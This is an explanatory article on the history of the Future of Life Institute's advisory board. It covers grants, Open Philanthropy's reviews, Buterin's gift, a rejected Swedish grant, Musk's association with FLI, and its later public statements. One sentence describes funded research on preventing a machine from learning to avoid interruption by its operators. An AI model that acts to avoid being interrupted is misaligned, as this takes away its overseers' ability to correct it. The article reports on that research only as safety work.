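Open Philanthropy provides the best evidence that the process was fair. Its staff read the proposals and the panel's written reports, and attended the final meeting. They concluded that the panel had consistently chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. However, Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of the staff members who took part in its decision was a research associate at Bostrom's institute and a friend of Dewey's. It also mentioned in a later review that some applicants had been concerned about the panel's composition, but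 did not say why.

Some overlap between advisers and grant recipients was hard to avoid in such a small field. At least 14 of the 37 lead recipients appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the guest list for the Puerto Rico conference. If FLI had barred its advisers from applying, it would have excluded Russell and Bostrom, two of the field's leading figures. A published recusal rule would have had a much smaller downside. By 2018 the field had grown, and none of the ten lead recipients in that year's round was a known adviser.

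The advisers' projects produced research on the intended subject. The Future of Life Institute lists a 2016 paper by Russell and three colleagues on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The paper describes a game in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants and has to work it out as they play. Bostrom's grant supported a paper by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to train a machine so that it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions by its operators. Rossi studied how to build ethical rules into systems that make decisions for groups of people.

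### Open Philanthropy's opinion of FLI

Open Philanthropy knew FLI better than most donors, and it was impressed overall. In 2015 it praised FLI for organising the Puerto Rico conference quickly and for attracting so many good proposals at short notice. But it felt that FLI had given it an overly optimistic impression of how many first-round proposals were very strong, perhaps because FLI was asking it for money at the time. It also thought that the schedule was too tight, and that pressure to keep budgets low may have driven away some strong applicants. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

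Open Philanthropy then gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, and this time it mentioned the board directly. FLI planned to have its "high-profile advisory board available for comment" to the media, and Open Philanthropy could imagine this improving public discussion of AI, which it considered often unclear and poorly informed. The effect would have depended on which adviser spoke to reporters, since Russell could correct a misunderstanding of machine learning but Freeman presumably could not. Open Philanthropy doubted that FLI's own news articles would do much to improve press coverage, though it acknowledged that it was early to judge.

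Open Philanthropy was also unsure how much FLI could achieve outside AI. It credited FLI with bringing "attention and credibility" to the risks of AI, but questioned whether other causes needed the same thing. Its main example was FLI's campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. The campaign had an early success at the MIT conference where Wilczek appeared, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city council had voted to withdraw its $1 billion pension fund from such companies. The vote didn't resolve Open Philanthropy's main doubt, which was whether divestment would change nuclear policy at all.

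In its later review, a year and a half into the research, Open Philanthropy judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less keen on the six policy and strategy projects. It named almost none of the projects, so its judgements can't be read as verdicts on the advisers' grants. Dewey, who had helped to run the programme, had joined Open Philanthropy's staff by then and supplied some of the judgements.

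### Researchers and the public

FLI seems to have understood that different advisers would impress different people. Newspapers had introduced it as the organisation that Hawking, Musk and Freeman advised. The notice of Musk's donation on Robohub, a website for roboticists, instead named "AI-researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi" among the members of FLI's board, and left out Freeman and Hawking.

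The best evidence that this kind of standing mattered involves the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. According to Open Philanthropy, one of the agency's programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's 2015 open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government research funding than it had expected. An official would have had little reason to consult Freeman or Alda, despite their fame. But Russell was a leading AI researcher before he advised FLI, and the agency would have taken him seriously anyway.

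AI researchers also became more willing to sign statements about FLI's central concern. In 2015 the organisers had left superintelligent machines out of the letter. Two years later FLI held a larger conference at Asilomar in California, with Russell, Rossi, Brynjolfsson, Bostrom and Musk among the 146 participants. They agreed on 23 principles for AI, which mention superintelligence and existential risk, and FLI counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signatories. The advisers can take some of the credit, along with the many researchers outside the board who had worked with FLI since Puerto Rico. AI had also improved quickly. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, years earlier than many experts had expected, and its win may have changed more researchers' minds than any conference did.

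## What happened to the board after 2018?

The Scientific Advisory Board has no known closing date. FLI kept the list of members for years after Hawking's death, began calling them "external advisors" around 2022, and had left them off its staff page by September 2026. Meanwhile, a huge gift of cryptocurrency let FLI hire a professional staff, and its association with Musk, once its best publicity, began to cause problems.

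### Hawking's death and the lean years

Hawking died in March 2018. In its annual report for that year, the Future of Life Institute mourned him as a member of the Scientific Advisory Board. Tegmark called him a "founding advisory board member" in the report's opening message, and wrote that the best way to honour him was to follow his advice and meet even seemingly insurmountable challenges with creativity, willpower and a positive attitude.

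FLI was still small, with a core team of six and volunteers who did work such as translating more than 30 pages of its website into Chinese. It spent $3 million in 2018, mostly on AI safety grants from Musk's pledge. GiveRadar's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of tax filings, lists revenue of $2.7 million in 2018 and $2.4 million in 2019. Revenue fell to $482,479 in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, even though Musk, Freeman and two Nobel laureates were still on the list of advisers that year.

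### From "Scientific Advisory Board" to "external advisors"

Wikipedia's editors based their March 2022 list on an FLI page they had last consulted in April 2020, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks.

The Future of Life Institute's undated *About us* describes the organisation as consisting of "a Core Team, a Board, and a Scientific Advisory Board". The text probably dates from 2022 or later. Its timeline ends with a $25 million grants programme announced in July 2021, and it mentions more than 20 full-time staff. FLI only began hiring in earnest in 2021 and named 19 staff in its annual report for 2022.

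The new name was in use by January 2023. That month the Swedish magazine Expo wrote that FLI had an "external advisory board", and VICE World News reported that Musk was "listed as an external adviser". VICE's reporter had read Expo's article, but he presumably also looked at FLI's list himself, because he mentioned Alda and professors from Harvard, Berkeley and MIT, who weren't in Expo's article. The old and new names may have overlapped on different pages of the website. By May 2023 Wikipedia's editors had also dropped the old name and used "advisors" instead, though they listed the same people.

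At some point the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its description of itself to "its Board, staff and external advisors", and that wording was still online in September 2026. But FLI's people page listed only directors and staff that month, and it still listed no advisors in late November. The mention of external advisors may be out of date, since the text around it still gave the number of staff as "20+" when the people page listed about 40.

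FLI removed the advisers' names from its website some time between January 2023 and September 2026. Its annual reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 each have a team page that lists directors and staff but no advisers. The 2022 report mentions a European Parliament vote of June 2023, so it was finished around then or later, but the reports don't show when FLI changed its website. There is also no record of when individual members left or whether anyone resigned.

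Some advisers still have profile pages on the Future of Life Institute's website, but a page doesn't prove that an adviser has a current role. In October 2025, Elon Musk's page listed him as founder of SpaceX and "Tesla Motors", a name the carmaker had dropped in 2017, and mentioned no position at FLI. Freeman's page doesn't mention one either.

### Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. FLI's tax filing for that year shows revenue of $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch, more than 1,100 times the figure for 2020. That revenue is less than the reported value of the gift, probably because the cryptocurrency's price was changing quickly.

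| Year | Revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.7 million | $3.0 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | $549.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $4.4 million | About $379 million |
| 2023 | $4.7 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million |

The revenue figures come from tax filings, except for the 2022 row, which is based on a financial statement that the Future of Life Institute supplied to the German parliament's lobbying register. The 2024 figures match those in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, another summary of the filings.

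Most of Buterin's gift soon left FLI's own accounts. FLI granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022, and its net assets fell to $11.6 million by the end of that year and $1.2 million a year later. The grants highlighted in its annual report for 2022 total only $3.7 million, about 1 percent of the amount it granted that year.

FLI nevertheless describes Buterin's gift as the source of an endowment, a fund that pays its running costs. FLI's net assets at the end of 2023 would have covered less than a month of that year's spending, so another organisation probably holds the endowment and passes money to FLI when needed. This would also explain why FLI reported income of about $85,000 for 2024 in its annual report but $21.3 million in its tax filing.

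The gift also made Musk less important to FLI as a donor. He gave another $4 million in 2021, eight times FLI's total revenue for 2020 but less than 1 percent of its revenue for 2021.

### What the staff took over

In the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report*, Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that FLI had been "largely volunteer-run" until 2021, with "a bare handful of staff". FLI named 19 staff for 2022 and 22 for 2024. In November 2026 it listed 39 people besides Aguirre, including 23 in policy, six in communications, and one person with "advisor" in his title, who covers the Middle East.

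Much of the FLI staff's work was too slow and detailed for well-known advisers who served part-time. In August 2021, for example, FLI sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can do many different tasks). Slovenia, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, proposed leaving such systems out of the EU's AI Act. FLI's staff kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for developers of these systems. FLI calls its role in this "instrumental", but that claim is hard to check because many other groups were also lobbying. FLI's spending on policy work rose from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024.

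The staff also dealt with the press. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report*, more than 1,300 articles had mentioned FLI in six months. FLI had counted just over 1,000 in all of 2015, when Hawking and Musk were often speaking about AI. The press officers' work doesn't explain the whole increase, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI a much bigger story. But FLI no longer needed a physicist or an actor to get reporters interested.

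FLI could still get Russell's help with particular projects, whether or not it listed him as an adviser. In 2023 it consulted him on its best-known open letter and approved $481,000 to support the research centre he had founded at Berkeley. He also sat on the panel for FLI's first AI Safety Index, which graded six AI companies on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* calls the panel independent. It may well have been independent of the companies, but Russell had been advising FLI for about ten years.

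### The Swedish grant offer

On 13 January 2023 Expo, which investigates racism and the far right, published an article whose headline called FLI an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit" that had offered money to Swedish Nazi sympathisers. Expo's reporters had found a letter, signed by Tegmark, in the public records of a Swedish county. In it he promised $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, an online newspaper that had published antisemitic articles and Holocaust revisionism. The foundation would receive the money once it had registered.

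The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step grantmaking process. The proposal passed the fourth step, a non-binding statement of intent, in August 2022, but failed the fifth, a closer check on the recipient. FLI told the foundation in November, a month before Expo got in touch, and paid nothing. It admitted that its first check had been inadequate and promised to ask unfamiliar organisations for more information in future.

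FLI made the story worse by answering badly. When Expo wrote to Tegmark in December, he replied that FLI had not approved any grants in Scandinavia and asked where the reporters had got their incorrect information. After they showed him the letter, he stopped responding. FLI later explained that his mother had died that day. But the next substantial reply came from a law firm, which didn't explain the letter either.

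Musk was not involved. The only personal connection Expo found was Tegmark's brother, a journalist who wrote for Nya Dagbladet, unpaid according to FLI. Tegmark complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk, that naming Musk in the headline was "unfair and misleading". He wrote that Musk was one of many prominent supporters and "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions". He told VICE World News the same thing and added that none of Musk's money would have gone to the foundation, but VICE still named Musk in its headline.

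Tegmark was right about the grant. Most of FLI's money came from Buterin, but far fewer readers would have recognised his name in a headline. FLI had benefited from reporters' focus on famous names in 2015, when they led with Hawking and Musk instead of the AI researchers. FLI also still listed Musk as an adviser, so he was more than a past donor.

VICE's reporter asked Tegmark how an organisation with such eminent advisers, from Harvard professors to Morgan Freeman, had come to make the offer. There is no sign that any of them had seen the proposal, and checking grants had never been their job. But a reader who sees their names listed may reasonably assume that they monitor the organisation's work.

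### The "Musk-backed" label

Reporters had been linking FLI with Musk for years. When FLI announced its first grants in 2015, NBC News ran the headline *Elon Musk-backed Group Awards Millions in Grants*. This was accurate, since Musk was paying for most of the grants, and it probably did FLI no harm.

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter eventually attracted over 33,000 signatures, including Musk's. Reuters described FLI as "Musk-backed", a label that had become less welcome. It was fair as a description of FLI's history but no longer described its finances well.

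Critics were asking whose interests the letter served. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher and co-author of a paper the letter cited, argued that the letter's priorities favoured FLI's supporters and neglected harms AI was already causing. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year, so a reader who thought of FLI as his organisation could suspect him of wanting his rivals to stop while he caught up.

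FLI's account of how it wrote the letter doesn't support that suspicion. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text after consulting Russell, Bengio, other AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories, presumably including Musk, first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

FLI has since distanced itself from the industry. As of August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that FLI "does not accept donations from AI companies" and that no donor except Tallinn, who is a director, has any part in its decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* extends the refusal to "Big Tech" in general. The rule in the FAQs covers companies, so it's less clear whether FLI would accept a personal gift from someone who owns one.

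Musk's company xAI was one of the six companies in the AI Safety Index, which gave FLI an obvious reason to stop listing him as an adviser. There is no evidence, however, that FLI took down the whole list because of him.

### Signatories instead of advisers

FLI still seeks the support of well-known people, but now it mostly asks them to sign statements. Seven Nobel laureates signed its 2022 letter against the use of nuclear weapons, compared with two who sat on the board.

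In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the actor Stephen Fry, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. FLI also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was provably safe and controllable.

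At least one of FLI's 13 known advisers, Wilczek, signed. He was one of at least four Nobel laureates on the list, along with Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the astrophysicist John Mather.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. Its demands included pre-release safety tests for consumer AI products and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Bannon, Rice, Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did organisations such as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By September more than a million people had signed. None of FLI's former advisers was among the most prominent endorsers, though some may well have signed.

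Bannon and Rice would be unlikely members of the same advisory board, but as signatories they only had to agree with a short text, and FLI didn't have to answer for anything else they said or did. Collecting signatures has its own risks. In 2023 pranksters added false names to the pause letter after someone shared it online too early, and FLI had to tighten its checks. Recruiting people from so many different groups also takes a lot of work. Tegmark had filled most of the original board himself, partly from people he already knew, whereas by 2026 FLI employed a liaison officer for American religious groups and an organiser for trade unions.
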